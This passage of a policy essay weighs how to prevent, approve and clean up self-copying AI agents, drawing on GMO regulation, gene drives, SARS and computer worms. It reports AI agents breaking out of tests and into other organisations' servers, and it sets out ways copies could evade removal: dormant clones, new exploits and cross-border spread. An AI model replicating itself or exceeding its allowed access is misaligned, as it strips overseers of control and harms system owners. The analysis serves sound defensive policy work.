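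Jacobstein wrote in 2006 that explicit discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation had "made acceptance difficult". Neither he nor Freitas and Merkle mention a developer who changed or abandoned a design because of the guidelines. This may be because nobody had a replicator to redesign. The guidelines are a useful collection of engineering ideas, but they provide no evidence that developers will follow voluntary rules when doing so costs them money. The NIH guidelines are better evidence, though NIH could withhold funding from laboratories that broke them.

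### The design rules applied to AI agents

Several of the Foresight rules have a counterpart that a company could use today, at least on computers it controls.

| Foresight rule | Counterpart for an agent | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| No replication in an uncontrolled environment | A network that allows connections only to listed computers | On the owner's network |
| Artificial vitamin | A model that runs only on the provider's servers | Where the agent cannot switch to another capable model |
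| Broadcast instructions | A central server that sends each agent one step at a time | While the owner controls the server |
| Control signals routed through the whole device | Model, passwords and command program on separate machines | Where no single password opens all three |
| Error-destroying code | Digital signatures on instructions and notes | Where the owner controls the program that checks them |
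| Termination date | Automatic deletion of a rented server | With a cooperating cloud company |
| Audit trail | Log of every copy and of the agent that requested it | For copies started through the approved system |
| Restricted access to development tools | Access to a model without its weights | For closed models |

Dependence on a hosted model is a better vitamin dependency than needing a key to unlock a weights file, because a copied agent needs a new answer from the provider at every step. But the dependency works only if the agent can't get a substitute elsewhere. An agent that can switch to an open-weight model is like the bacteria that got DAP from dead cells nearby. This safeguard will weaken as open models improve.

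Broadcast control would stop a helper agent from continuing its owner's plan after losing contact, because the agent would have only the instruction for its current step. A failed connection would also stop legitimate work, and anyone who took over the central server could command every agent. The design makes agents easier to stop, but it doesn't ensure that whoever controls them means well. Criminals often control hijacked devices from central servers in much the same way.

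The error-destroying code addresses a problem that software hardly has. Computers copy files almost perfectly and can easily detect accidental changes. AI models also tolerate small errors, so developers routinely round the numbers in a weights file to make it smaller. Deliberate changes, such as an agent rewriting its own instructions, are a greater worry. The owner could add a digital signature to the approved instructions, a code that stops matching if anyone alters the text, and have the starting program reject anything else. The program should also reject unsigned notes from earlier agents, like those that helped Anthropic's agents improve. However, the owner could not enforce these checks on a stranger's computer.

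Audit trails probably carry over best to AI. Each helper agent could have an identity number, and a log could record which agent requested it, which model it runs, who owns it and when it should stop. The log has to be on a machine that the agents cannot alter. If the cloud company bills for 43 servers and the log lists 40, someone should investigate the three unlisted servers.

The distinction between products and the tools for making them is harder to maintain. A water filter cannot build another filter, but a model that writes software is a product that can also make tools, including the software an agent would need to copy itself. A company can sell a closed model's answers without releasing the weights, but anyone who downloads open weights also gets the tool that produces the answers.

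### Whether useful agents need to copy themselves

Suppose a company's agent has to check 40,000 invoices overnight. It divides them among 40 helpers, each running the same model on a rented server. Forbidding this would be unreasonable.

But the agent doesn't have to create the helpers itself. It can send a request to a launcher, an ordinary program with fixed rules. The launcher starts as many as 40 helpers on the owner's account, records them and deletes their servers in the morning. Neither the agent nor its helpers need access to the weights file or permission to rent servers. The company gets up to 40 times the capacity without a free-standing replicator, much as Phoenix and Drexler's factory would increase production with fixed tools.

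The launcher should refuse requests from helpers to start more agents, or at least count them towards the same limit. If every helper could start 40 more, the third generation would contain 64,000 agents. A mistake in the instructions could cause this even if no agent tried to escape.

Companies may also copy an agent to replace one lost when a server fails, or to move it closer to the data it uses. Ordinary programs already restart and move website software in this way, and they can do the same for agents. Even on a ship or spacecraft that is out of contact for weeks, a launcher program on board could manage the computers. Few commercial tasks, if any, seem to require an agent to install itself on a computer nobody has assigned to it.

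Developers may object that launchers are inconvenient. Giving an agent full access to a cloud account takes a few minutes, while someone has to set a launcher's limits and change them when the work changes. That extra work is a burden, especially for a small company, but cloud providers could reduce it by offering a standard launcher. A rule could then require anyone who wants an agent to copy itself to explain why a launcher would not be enough. Researchers who study replication would have a good reason, and they would need the containment described earlier.

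A launcher differs from the molecular factory in that it cannot make the underlying model harmless. A factory tool is useless outside the factory because nobody gave it the other abilities a replicator needs. In RepliBench, the AI Security Institute tested abilities that resemble several on the nanotechnology list. Obtaining computing power is like finding raw materials, and installing a replica is like building a copy.

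A developer cannot easily remove these abilities, because customers pay for them. Anyone who steals the weights or legally downloads them can run the model without the launcher and give it whatever access they like. Requiring launchers would therefore help most in preventing accidents with closed models at companies that follow the rules.

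## Approving release: rules for genetically modified organisms

People who download an open-weight model can run it without launchers or logs, so a regulator has to act before the developer publishes the weights. Governments have made similar decisions about releasing genetically modified organisms since the 1980s. Their procedures suit organisms that somebody can withdraw, such as most crops, but work poorly for organisms that keep spreading by themselves.

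### The European sequence

European rules cover genetically modified organisms from the laboratory to the market. A 2009 directive covers contained work with modified micro-organisms and sorts it into four risk classes. The European Union directive on deliberate release applies when somebody wants to put a modified organism into the environment without specific containment measures. It has one procedure for experiments (Part B) and another for products (Part C), and both use the same method for assessing environmental risks, according to biosafety.be's *EU regulatory framework*.

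For an experiment, the researcher applies to the authority of the country where it takes place. The application includes a technical description, a risk assessment and a monitoring plan. The authority must consult the public and answer within 90 days, not counting time it spends waiting for more information. The researcher may not start without its written consent. A researcher who learns of a new risk during the experiment must act on it at once and tell the authority, which can change the conditions or end the experiment.

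Assessors judge each case separately, because a gene that is harmless in one plant may cause problems in another. For oilseed rape that tolerates a weedkiller, for example, they first work out what could go wrong. The rape might cross with wild turnip and produce weeds that the weedkiller no longer kills. They estimate how much damage that would do, and how likely it is given how far the pollen travels and which relatives grow nearby. From these estimates they judge the size of the risk, choose precautions such as a strip of bare ground around the field, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Throughout, they compare the modified plant with its unmodified parent so that they assess only the hazards the modification adds.

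Under the step-by-step principle, a crop might move from a greenhouse to a small fenced plot and then to several large fields, with a review of the results before each move. The directive's preamble adds that no organism should be considered for the market until it has been satisfactorily field-tested in the ecosystems it could affect.

A company that wants to sell the organism applies to one EU country's authority, which has 90 days to write an assessment. The other EU countries and the European Commission then have 60 days to object. If none of them objects, the company can get consent after about 150 days. Objections that the countries can't settle among themselves go to a vote at EU level. The company must label the product and monitor it for both the effects predicted in its risk assessment and unexpected ones. Most modified crops now go through a separate regulation on food and feed,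 which uses the same principles for environmental risk.

The first consent lasts at most ten years, but a company that applies for renewal in time may continue selling until the authorities decide. MON 810, an insect-resistant maize, received its consent in 1998 under the previous directive. Its developer applied for renewal in 2007, and farmers went on growing it for well over a decade while the application was pending. A regulator that wants consent for an AI model to expire should make the consent lapse on a fixed date unless the regulator has renewed it.

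### A shorter route for gene-edited plants

The EU currently applies the full approval sequence to gene-edited plants, because its highest court decided in 2018 that they count as genetically modified organisms. That will change under a law on new genomic techniques, which the European Parliament adopted on 17 June 2026 by 431 votes to 201, with 29 abstentions, according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026).

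The law creates two categories of plants, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*. NGT-1 plants have a limited number of genetic changes, of kinds that conventional breeding could also produce. Once an authority verifies this, the law treats them like conventional plants, although seed bags must carry a label. NGT-2 plants have more extensive changes and stay under the existing rules, including risk assessment and authorisation. Plants that tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides can't qualify as NGT-1. The law will apply two years after it enters into force, so developers can't use the NGT-1 route before mid-2028.

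The European Commission's draft Biotech Act would also amend the release directive and add provisions specifically for modified micro-organisms, according to Applied Microbiology International.

A rule on AI could offer a similar shortcut to a developer who shows that a new model is no better at replicating itself than models anyone can already download. This would spare regulators pointless work, but the rule would need a fixed baseline. If each of 20 successive models could be 5 per cent better than the one before, the last would be about 165 per cent better than the original baseline, and nobody would have reviewed the increase.

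### Three American agencies

The United States has no general law on genetically modified organisms. Three agencies regulate them under the 1986 Coordinated Framework, as the Congressional Research Service's *USDA’s SECURE Rule to Regulate Agricultural Biotechnology* describes. For maize that makes its own insecticide, the Department of Agriculture (USDA) considers whether the plant could become a pest, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates the insecticide, and the Food and Drug Administration evaluates the maize as food.

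Dividing a product this way lets each agency use its own expertise, but the divisions may fail in practice when grain is mixed in storage. EPA approved one insect-resistant maize, StarLink, only as animal feed, and in 2000 campaigners found it in taco shells.

USDA's rules have changed twice in five years. The older rules depend largely on whether the developer used a plant pest, such as a bacterium that carries genes into plants, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Seeks Input on Future Biotechnology Regulation*. In 2016 USDA concluded that a mushroom edited to brown more slowly needed no approval, because it contained no DNA from a plant pest. In 2020 the department adopted the SECURE rule, which depended more on the properties of the finished plant and exempted some plants.

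A federal court in California struck down the SECURE rule on 2 December 2024. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) restarted the older procedures between January and March 2025 (APHIS's *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*) and was still using them in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA’s Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026). Developers must again apply for a release permit at least 120 days in advance, or give 30 days' notice if the release needs only a notification (PolicyRisk's *Court Ruling Sends Gene-Engineered Organism Rules Back in Time*). In May 2026 APHIS asked the public how it should regulate in future. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell quotes APHIS's admission that the regulations "do not take clear notice of substantial advances in biotechnology since the late 1980s".

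The United States could apply the Coordinated Framework to AI by making one agency responsible for medical chatbots and another for trading software. But at least for self-replication, a single agency should be responsible for all uses, because a model's ability to copy itself isn't tied to what it is used for. The same downloaded model can answer patients' questions in one place and break into routers in another.

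### Consent between countries

Seeds and animals cross borders, so a national approval can affect other countries. The Cartagena Protocol deals with this through advance informed agreement. Before the first shipment of a living modified organism intended for release in the importing country, that country must receive a notification with a risk assessment. It has 90 days to acknowledge the notification and 270 days to decide. A failure to respond doesn't count as consent, and the country may refuse even if the scientific evidence is uncertain. In Kenya, the National Biosafety Authority does this work, according to KBC's *NBA reaffirms commitment to biosafety, environmental protection* (2026).

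Shipments for contained use are exempt, and grain for eating or processing goes through a simpler procedure. The United States has never joined the Protocol, although its exporters must still obey the laws of the countries they sell to.

The Protocol's members met in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026 as part of a larger biodiversity conference. Delegates at an earlier scientific meeting had disagreed about how to assess and manage the risks of living modified organisms, according to IISD's *CBD Subsidiary Bodies Focus on GBF Implementation Progress Monitoring*. The conference adopted decisions on risk assessment for these organisms and on synthetic biology. The Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity announced the decisions in *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), which mentions no change to advance informed agreement.

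This procedure depends on a physical shipment, such as a crate of seed, that an exporter sends to a chosen country and customs officers can hold. A developer who publishes model weights on a website doesn't choose who downloads them, and people in most countries can have a copy within hours. Under the same procedure, nearly every country would have to consent before publication.

### Mosquitoes that die out and mosquitoes that don't

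Several governments have approved releases of insects engineered to die out. The company Oxitec breeds *Aedes aegypti* mosquitoes, which spread dengue, with a gene that kills female offspring before they mature. It releases only males, which don't bite. Their sons survive and carry the gene into the next generation.

In a stable population, each male leaves on average one son and one daughter. The son of a released male passes the gene to half of his offspring, and the daughters that inherit it die, so he leaves an average of 0.5 sons that carry it. The reproduction number, R, is therefore about 0.5, and the gene fades. A thousand male carriers would leave about 125 male carriers after three generations and about one after ten.

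Field trials roughly match this. In the Florida Keys in 2021, Oxitec released almost five million mosquitoes over seven months and collected more than 22,000 eggs. The company reported that every female that inherited the gene died before adulthood, and that the gene vanished from the wild population within two to three months, or about three generations. In the Brazilian city of Indaiatuba, Oxitec's releases cut wild mosquito numbers by up to 96 per cent in the treated neighbourhoods. These results come from the company, and reducing mosquito numbers doesn't necessarily reduce dengue.

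A self-limiting gene doesn't guarantee that the other genes released with it will disappear. In the laboratory, a few per cent of an earlier Oxitec strain's offspring survived to adulthood. After about two years of releases of that strain in Jacobina, also in Brazil, researchers led by Jeffrey Powell of Yale University found that between 10 and 60 per cent of the mosquitoes they sampled carried some of its ordinary genes, depending on the sample and the method. Nobody has shown that these genes did any harm. The journal later attached an expression of concern about how the paper presented its results.

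If an authority changes its mind about any of these mosquitoes, it can tell the company to stop releasing them, and the population largely returns to what it was. It can't reverse a gene drive this way, because a gene drive is a genetic element that passes to more than the usual half of an animal's offspring. One common design cuts the matching chromosome where the drive would sit. The cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it, so an animal that inherited one copy passes the drive to nearly all its offspring.

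Suppose the copying never fails, the drive does its carriers no harm, and the animals mate at random. An animal produces eggs or sperm without the drive only if both its parents gave it a drive-free chromosome. If the share of drive-free chromosomes is *q* in one generation, it is *q*² in the next. If 99 per cent of chromosomes are drive-free at the start, the share after *n* generations is 0.99^(2^*n*), which is about 8 per cent after eight generations and less than 1 in 20,000 after ten. Malaria mosquitoes can produce ten generations in a year.

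Researchers at Imperial College London tested a gene drive that makes female malaria mosquitoes infertile. In their 2018 cage experiments, it spread to every mosquito within 7 to 11 generations, and both populations died out. Wild populations would probably be harder to eliminate because they are spread out and may evolve resistance.

No one has yet released gene-drive mosquitoes into the wild, according to UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves*. The research project Target Malaria hopes to start field trials in an African country by 2030. Burkina Faso, one of its host countries, suspended its work in August 2025 and later terminated the project there, citing biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty.

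### Where national consent fails

If one West African government approved a gene drive and its neighbour refused, a successful drive would probably spread to the neighbour's mosquitoes anyway. The Cartagena Protocol requires a government to notify potentially affected countries of an accidental movement of modified organisms, but those countries would have no opportunity to refuse. Ifedayo Adetifa, who formerly ran Nigeria's disease control agency, wants African countries to assess the evidence themselves and make the final decision. That is a reasonable demand, but it doesn't settle what happens when two countries disagree.

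The step-by-step principle also stops working for gene drives. A trial in one village may spread across a continent, so there is no small-scale release to learn from first. Researchers have suggested running trials on remote islands or using drives designed to run out after several generations. Both would help, but boats could carry the organisms off an island, and a temporary drive is a different product from the permanent one, so testing it may not show how the permanent one would behave.

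Members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, the treaty behind the Cartagena Protocol, agreed in 2018 that releases of gene drives should follow case-by-case risk assessment and, where appropriate, the consent of affected indigenous peoples and local communities. But they have not agreed how strictly to control gene drives. Down To Earth's *Amid concurrence and disagreement over various issues, SBSTTA28 ends in Nairobi* (2026) dates the first of a series of expert groups on synthetic biology to 2014. Sirinathsinghji and Lim (2026) write in *CBD*, a report for the campaign group Third World Network, that the talks of summer 2026 "inched forward".

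### The charge that approval is slow and costly

Developers of modified organisms have always complained about the approval process. The consultancy Phillips McDougall surveyed six large companies for an industry group in 2011 and put the average cost of bringing a new crop trait to market at $136 million, about a quarter of it for regulatory work. Small firms and universities can rarely pay that much, so strict rules may have helped the large seed companies that critics of modified crops dislike most.

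The European record looks especially bad. Pioneer, an American seed company, applied in 2001 to have its maize 1507 grown in the EU. The EU's scientific advisers gave a favourable opinion in 2005. In 2013 an EU court ruled that the European Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the application. The next year, 19 of the 28 member governments still opposed approval.

USDA's experience supports the complaint. In a May 2026 request for comments, quoted by Bergeson & Campbell, APHIS reported that its evaluations had not found that engineered plants and microbes pose materially different risks from conventional ones.

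Defenders of the rules can reply that the review sometimes prevents a mistake. In the 1990s Pioneer put a gene from Brazil nuts into soybeans to make them more nutritious. Tests with blood from people allergic to Brazil nuts showed that the soybeans would probably make them ill, and the company dropped the product. The procedure also isn't to blame for all the delays. The European directive allows a decision in about five months, but maize 1507 took much longer because governments didn't want it.

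A good safety record for crops is weak evidence that gene drives are safe. Maize can hardly survive without a farmer, so a mistaken approval does limited damage. The complaint about cost therefore seems right for the hundredth variety of a familiar crop, which is roughly what the new European law covers. It seems much weaker for the first organism designed to persist.

Delaying the release of a gene drive can kill people. Malaria caused about 610,000 deaths in 2024. If a gene drive could prevent a tenth of them, each year of waiting would mean about 61,000 preventable deaths. An authority should count those deaths, even though it can end an unnecessary delay by approving the release later and may be unable to reverse a harmful release.

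### Hosted models and published weights

The European sequence suits a hosted model, which runs only on its provider's servers. The provider can offer it to 100 customers, then to 10,000, and shut off access if something goes wrong. Each review can cover a particular combination of model and tools. Consent can expire because the provider can switch the model off, though ten years would be far too long for software that changes every few months. No such consent exists at present. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a model trained with more than a set amount of computation has to notify the Commission within two weeks, but doesn't have to wait for permission to release it.

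A developer can't publish a single weights file in stages, but it can publish smaller versions of a model first. OpenAI did this with its language model GPT-2 in 2019, releasing four versions in order of size between February and November, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and looking for misuse along the way. Each release was irreversible, but the smaller models provided some evidence about the next one. This method is less reliable for predicting whether a model can copy itself. In the Fudan tests, models below a certain general ability never did, so a small model's failure could give false reassurance about a large one.

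Restricting who can get a model's weights has worked less well. In February 2023 Meta began sharing the weights of its LLaMA models with approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them publicly.

In these respects, publishing weights is like releasing a self-sustaining organism. An important difference is that a gene drive spreads through mating whether or not anyone wants it, while people make nearly all the copies of an open model because they find it useful. They stop downloading it when something better appears. A hosting site can also slow its spread by removing the file, and a court can punish someone who misuses the model.

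The difference shrinks as the model becomes better at replication. The weights are the one part of a self-copying agent that most people can't make. Once a capable model is public, a single user who connects it to the right tools could start it making copies that keep spreading without anyone's help.

### One model at each European gate

Suppose a developer wants to publish a model with 20 billion parameters. On an isolated network, with good tools, the model can do each step of replication on its own but completes the whole cycle in only 4 of 100 trials. The developer applies for approval under a rule that follows the European sequence.

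| Gate | Evidence the authority would want | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Contained work | Success rates with the best available tools, including after extra training by an authorised laboratory | Yes, for today's tools |
| Experimental release | A risk assessment, a monitoring plan and results from a limited group of users | Yes, if the model stays on the developer's servers |
| Field test | The reproduction number on the kinds of computers the model could reach | No, only simulations |
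| Market consent | A way to find copies, stop them and end their use when consent expires | No |

The model could pass the first gate. Four successes in 100 trials are compatible with a true rate of up to about 10 per cent, so the authority might ask for several hundred more trials, which would take some computing time. It would also want a comparison with models that are already public, much as European assessors compare a modified plant with its parent.

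At the second gate, the developer could let 500 vetted customers use the model on its servers for three months. It would learn how often agents tried to install themselves somewhere without permission and whether customers had asked them to. The trial would provide useful evidence about accidents but poor evidence about crime, because customers would know the developer was watching, and anyone who intended to misuse the model would wait for the weights to be released.

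The third gate, the field trial, is hard to apply to self-copying AI. Agronomists can put a trial plot far from any related plant. The internet has no equivalent site, because a test network is isolated only if it is disconnected from the internet. Recruiting households willing to have their televisions attacked wouldn't solve this, since an agent that can break into a volunteer's television can also break into a neighbor's. Anthropic's network of undefended simulated devices is about the closest anyone has come to an equivalent.

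Without a field test, the authority has to guess R. If an agent finds 20 vulnerable computers before somebody removes it, and succeeds against 4 per cent of them, R is 0.8 and the spread dies out. If better tools later raise its success rate to 8 per cent, R is 1.6 and the spread grows. Such an improvement is quite possible, since Anthropic's note-leaving agents nearly doubled their success rate. A model with partial ability may therefore be safe when it is published and dangerous a year later, even though its weights have not changed.

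At the final approval stage, the developer could provide a fingerprint of the model file and count downloads from official sites, but it would lose track of copies that people passed on or altered. A consent that expired after two years would oblige honest companies to stop using the model, but it wouldn't remove the model from anyone else's disk.

### Deciding about open weights

On this evidence, the authority would approve the hosted service but refuse publication of the weights. That refusal may be a mistake, because open weights have benefits that the sequence doesn't measure.

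Much of what is known about self-copying agents comes from open models. The Fudan researchers tested only open models, and Palisade and Anthropic relied on them for important parts of their experiments. Outsiders can examine an open model without asking its developer, and can repeat each other's work on the same file. Open models also let a hospital keep patients' records on its own machines, and a business that has built products on an open model doesn't have to worry that the provider will raise prices or withdraw the model.

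Supporters of open weights also fear that a few companies will control AI. Similarly, IFOAM Organics Europe, which represents organic farmers, told Food Ingredients First that patents on gene-edited plants could concentrate control of the food system. An expensive approval procedure for AI would probably favour large developers, as such procedures seem to have favoured large companies in agriculture.

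The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration weighed these arguments in 2024 and advised the government to monitor open models for risks but not restrict them yet. That advice was sensible for the models of the time, which could not complete the replication cycle, but it gives less guidance about a model that sometimes can.

The authority could decide many applications by comparing the new model with those already public. Suppose the new model completes the cycle in 4 of 100 trials. If people can already download a model that does as well, refusing the new one protects nobody, and the authority should approve it by the shorter route. If the best public model succeeds in only 1 of 100, releasing the new one would quadruple the success rate available to criminals. The authority could then permit hosted use and reconsider releasing the weights after a year. In the meantime,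 researchers could study the weights on the developer's premises, and device makers could repair the flaws the model had exploited. Because the delay would harm users, the authority should have to justify it again at each renewal.

All of this depends on the authority being able to prevent a release. The best open model in Palisade's tests came from the Chinese company Alibaba, and an American or European refusal would not have kept it off the internet. A gene drive approved by one government could spread into neighbouring countries that had refused it, and model weights published in one country can likewise be downloaded in others. A country with the best developers may slow the spread of the most capable models by refusing to let them publish, but any other country will need agreements with the countries where the best developers are.

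## Finding and removing copies after an escape

An authority may still have to deal with an agent it refused to approve, because a thief may steal the weights, a test network may leak, or a developer in another country may publish the weights. In October 2026, *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) still classed the full escape of an AI as hypothetical, although AI systems had already broken out of tests and into other organisations' computers. The best evidence about clean-ups therefore comes from a disease, a weed and two computer worms. In each case, people had to notice the escape, find out where the copies had gone, and remove them faster than new ones appeared.

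### How fast removal has to be

Let *N* be the number of running copies, *b* the rate at which each copy makes new ones, and *r* the rate at which defenders remove them. Then

d*N*/d*t* = (*b* − *r*)*N*.

The population grows when *b* is larger than *r* and shrinks when it is smaller. A copy lasts 1/*r* days on average and makes *b*/*r* others in that time, so *b*/*r* is the reproduction number, R.

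Suppose, as an illustration, that copies double every 4 days when nobody removes any. One copy becomes about 180 in 30 days and about 33,000 in 60. To shrink the population, defenders must remove more than about 16 per cent of all copies every day (1 − 2^(−1/4)). If they remove 25 per cent a day, the number halves about every six days, and getting from 33,000 copies down to one takes about three months. Starting on day 30 instead of day 60 would halve that time.

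If defenders removed 90 per cent of the copies in a one-day sweep and then stopped, the population would return to its old size in only about 13 days.

The equation treats *b* as constant, which is reasonable only at the start. Growth slows as a replicator runs out of new hosts, and defenders can slow it sooner by making hosts immune. If a share *p* of the population is immune, a patient who would have infected R others infects only R(1 − *p*). That number falls below 1 when *p* exceeds the vaccination threshold, 1 − 1/R. In software, the threshold is the share of vulnerable machines that owners have to patch. It is 33 per cent if R is 1.5, 67 per cent if R is 3, and 90 per cent if R is 10.

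Patching also reduces the share of copies that defenders must remove. In the example above, patching half of the vulnerable machines would roughly halve *b*, so defenders would need to remove only about 8 per cent of copies a day. These figures assume that copies reach machines at random. An agent that could tell remotely which machines were unpatched would waste fewer attempts, so defenders would have to remove a larger share each day.

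### SARS and the bentgrass

SARS began in southern China in November 2002 and spread internationally from late February 2003, according to WHO's *Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2004). Without controls, each patient infected about three others by common estimates, so health workers had to prevent about two-thirds of infections. With no vaccine, they isolated patients and traced their contacts. This worked largely because people with SARS rarely infected anyone before they felt ill.

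Taiwan had only 23 probable cases in the first month of its SARS outbreak. In mid-April one hospital let its infection control lapse, and the outbreak reached 674 cases and 84 deaths. The authorities improved surveillance and persuaded people to check themselves for fever and report quickly to clinics, which shortened the time between first symptoms and isolation. Doctors isolated the last known patient on 15 June. WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2003) announced on 5 July that all known chains of transmission had ended, but warned that the effort had strained health systems to their limits.

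SARS takes up to about 10 days to cause symptoms, so WHO considered a chain of infection broken once 20 days, twice that period, had passed without a new case.

Creeping bentgrass was much harder to remove. Scotts Miracle-Gro and Monsanto engineered this golf course grass to survive the weedkiller Roundup. In 2003 a strong wind blew seed out of a field trial in central Oregon. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) made Scotts responsible for eliminating the grass and fined it $500,000 in 2007, the legal maximum according to Newsweek's *USDA Agrees to Not Regulate Genetically Modified Grass On the Loose*.

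Meanwhile Scotts had planted another field, across the Snake River in Idaho, and removed it after the 2006 harvest, according to a press report reproduced in GMWatch's *Scotts unveils eradication plan for GMO bentgrass*. No inspector noticed that the grass had crossed into Oregon's Malheur County. In October 2010 a resident there sent a weed scientist a sample of grass that Roundup would not kill (Lies, 2010, *GMO bentgrass found in Eastern Oregon*). By then the bentgrass was growing along several miles of irrigation canals. Researchers found that it had passed its Roundup resistance on to other grasses, according to Total Landscape Care's *Genetically modified grass appears likely to keep spreading*.

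USDA stopped regulating the grass on 17 January 2017 (Center for Biological Diversity's *USDA Grants Final Approval for Invasive GE Grass* (2017)). OPB's *Federal approval of GMO grass seed sparks outcry* (2017) describes the grass as still spreading despite efforts to eradicate it, but six months later Scotts claimed "significant progress", according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Scotts reports ‘significant progress’ in eliminating GE bentgrass* (2017). These accounts could both be true of different places. Fourteen years after the first escape, the company still did not claim to have finished. The grass grows in irrigation ditches and traps sediment there, though it hasn't caused the catastrophe some campaigners predicted. Jerry Erstrom of the county weed board said in High Country News' *Genetically modified grass creeps across eastern Oregon* that USDA had taken the problem away from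 Scotts and left it with farmers and the irrigation district.

### The Morris worm and Conficker

Robert Morris released his worm on 2 November 1988. It reached roughly 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time, though that figure was little more than a guess. The worm kept reinfecting the same machines, which slowed them so much that administrators noticed it within hours. Restarting a computer cleared it, but neighbouring machines soon infected it again unless somebody had fixed the flaws the worm used. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and Purdue analysed the worm and sent out fixes, and the network was largely back to normal within days. Some sites had disconnected themselves for protection, which delayed the warnings and fixes reaching them.

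Conficker appeared in November 2008, a few weeks after Microsoft published a patch for the flaw it exploited. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that about a third of machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. The worm still spread explosively. By the threshold formula, a worm that keeps growing when two-thirds of machines are immune must have an R above 3. This is only a rough inference, because a second version also spread through USB drives and weak passwords, which the patch didn't block.

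Computers infected with Conficker tried to contact 250 new internet addresses a day, and Conficker's author needed to register only one of them to send new instructions. A coalition of companies and researchers, later called the Conficker Working Group, registered or blocked the addresses first. The author responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day. The group had less than three weeks to arrange blocking with more than 100 countries, and it mostly succeeded. In The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), written for the US Department of Homeland Security, members called cutting off the author their biggest success and failing to clean the infected computers their biggest failure.

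Asghari and colleagues measured that failure from records of infected machines trying to reach the blocked addresses. Infections peaked around the end of 2010, apparently because the worm had run out of vulnerable machines, and then fell by 37 per cent a year in the median country. Nearly a million machines still carried the worm after six years. At the median rate, it would take about 30 years to reduce a million infections to one.

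Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but Asghari and colleagues found no visible effect on how fast Conficker infections declined. Internet providers may have ignored Conficker because its author could no longer use it. That was short-sighted, since infected computers were open to other attacks. Depending on how the researchers matched addresses, 6 to 15 per cent of those infected with GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous program, also showed signs of Conficker.

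| Case | How people recognised it | What removed it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | Fever, then examination | Isolation and contact tracing | Known spread over by July 2003 |
| Bentgrass | Survived Roundup; genetic test | Clearing each patch | Not finished in 2017 |
| Morris worm | Overloaded computers | Restarts and repairs | Largely gone within days |
| Conficker | Contact with blocked addresses | Patches, removal tools, new computers | Nearly a million infections after six years |

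Technical difficulty explains only part of these differences, because a patch for Conficker existed before the worm infected any computers. The people who could remove SARS and the Morris worm also suffered from them or saw the damage directly. Conficker's remaining hosts were mostly home computers whose owners noticed nothing, and nobody looked for the bentgrass until a weedkiller failed to kill it. Owners of household devices would probably also fail to notice an AI agent running quietly on them.

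### What would help against an AI agent

Copies with the same weights have the same weaknesses. Once defenders capture one, they can study it in containment, and any method that stops it should stop the others. But nobody can read an agent's plans from a file of billions of numbers, the way programmers could read the Morris worm's code to learn what it would do next. Defenders can also search other machines for the same file, much as a genetic test identifies the bentgrass, but an altered copy would have a different fingerprint, so the search could miss it.

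Network monitoring would probably detect the transfer of a large model. Running one also takes powerful processors, which cloud companies meter and bill for, so a copy on rented servers leaves records with a company that can switch it off. Small models on home devices would leave much less evidence.

Patches now reach many phones and computers automatically, often within days. This is probably the biggest improvement since 2008, though it does nothing for devices whose makers have stopped issuing updates.

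### What would make removal harder

An agent can undo a successful patching campaign by adapting. If its R is 3 when every machine is vulnerable, patching 70 per cent of machines lowers R to 0.9 and the spread dies out. If the agent then finds a second flaw in half of the patched machines, 65 per cent of all machines are vulnerable and R rises to about 2. Conficker's author needed weeks to write each new version. An agent that can find flaws by itself might take less time, and different copies might find different flaws.

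Copies can also lie idle. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) warns that a hostile AI under containment might leave dormant clones on scattered devices and restart once people relax their controls. WHO could declare a SARS outbreak over after 20 days without new cases because the disease has a limited incubation period. A stored weights file has no such limit, so a month without detected activity would be weak evidence that no copies remain.

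Investigators have had trouble tracing even agents that did not hide well. OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. In the illustration, the eight days from 11 to 19 July would be enough for two doublings. Rzeczpospolita's *AI wymknęła się spod kontroli. Ujawniono szczegóły. W sprawie jest „polski wątek”*, citing Reuters, reports that outside teams later found traces of OpenAI's agents on at least 23 websites, and that one of the investigators said nobody knew the total. In the fictional escape in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), several outside copies are already running by the time researchers try to isolate the original.

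National borders slow defenders more than they slow software. In one of Palisade's tests, an agent left copies on computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. Police in one of these countries generally cannot seize a server in another without that country's help. The Conficker group faced a mild version of this problem. SecurityWeek reported that national address registries had to follow local laws that sometimes hindered blocking.

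The most important difference from Conficker is that an agent may not need instructions from its author. Computers infected with Conficker did, so blocking the addresses they contacted made them nearly harmless, even if nobody removed the worm. An agent with its own weights and goals would keep operating after defenders cut off its communications. Defenders would have something like a central off switch only if the agent relied on a company's hosted model.

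Copies could spread too fast for any of these measures to work. In Palisade's simulation, the fastest agent produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours, although the simulation assumed unlimited targets with weak defences and Palisade calls the figure an upper limit. At anything close to that speed, only automatic defences would act in time.

### Powers to settle beforehand

Automatic responses are the fastest. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, modelled on the trading halts used when markets crash, for AI systems that run out of control by accident. Against an AI that resists, he prefers steps that officials authorise one at a time. For self-copying agents, the first step should probably be automatic in both cases, because suspending a rented server does little harm if the alarm is false, and the owner may need weeks to work out why the agent was copying itself.

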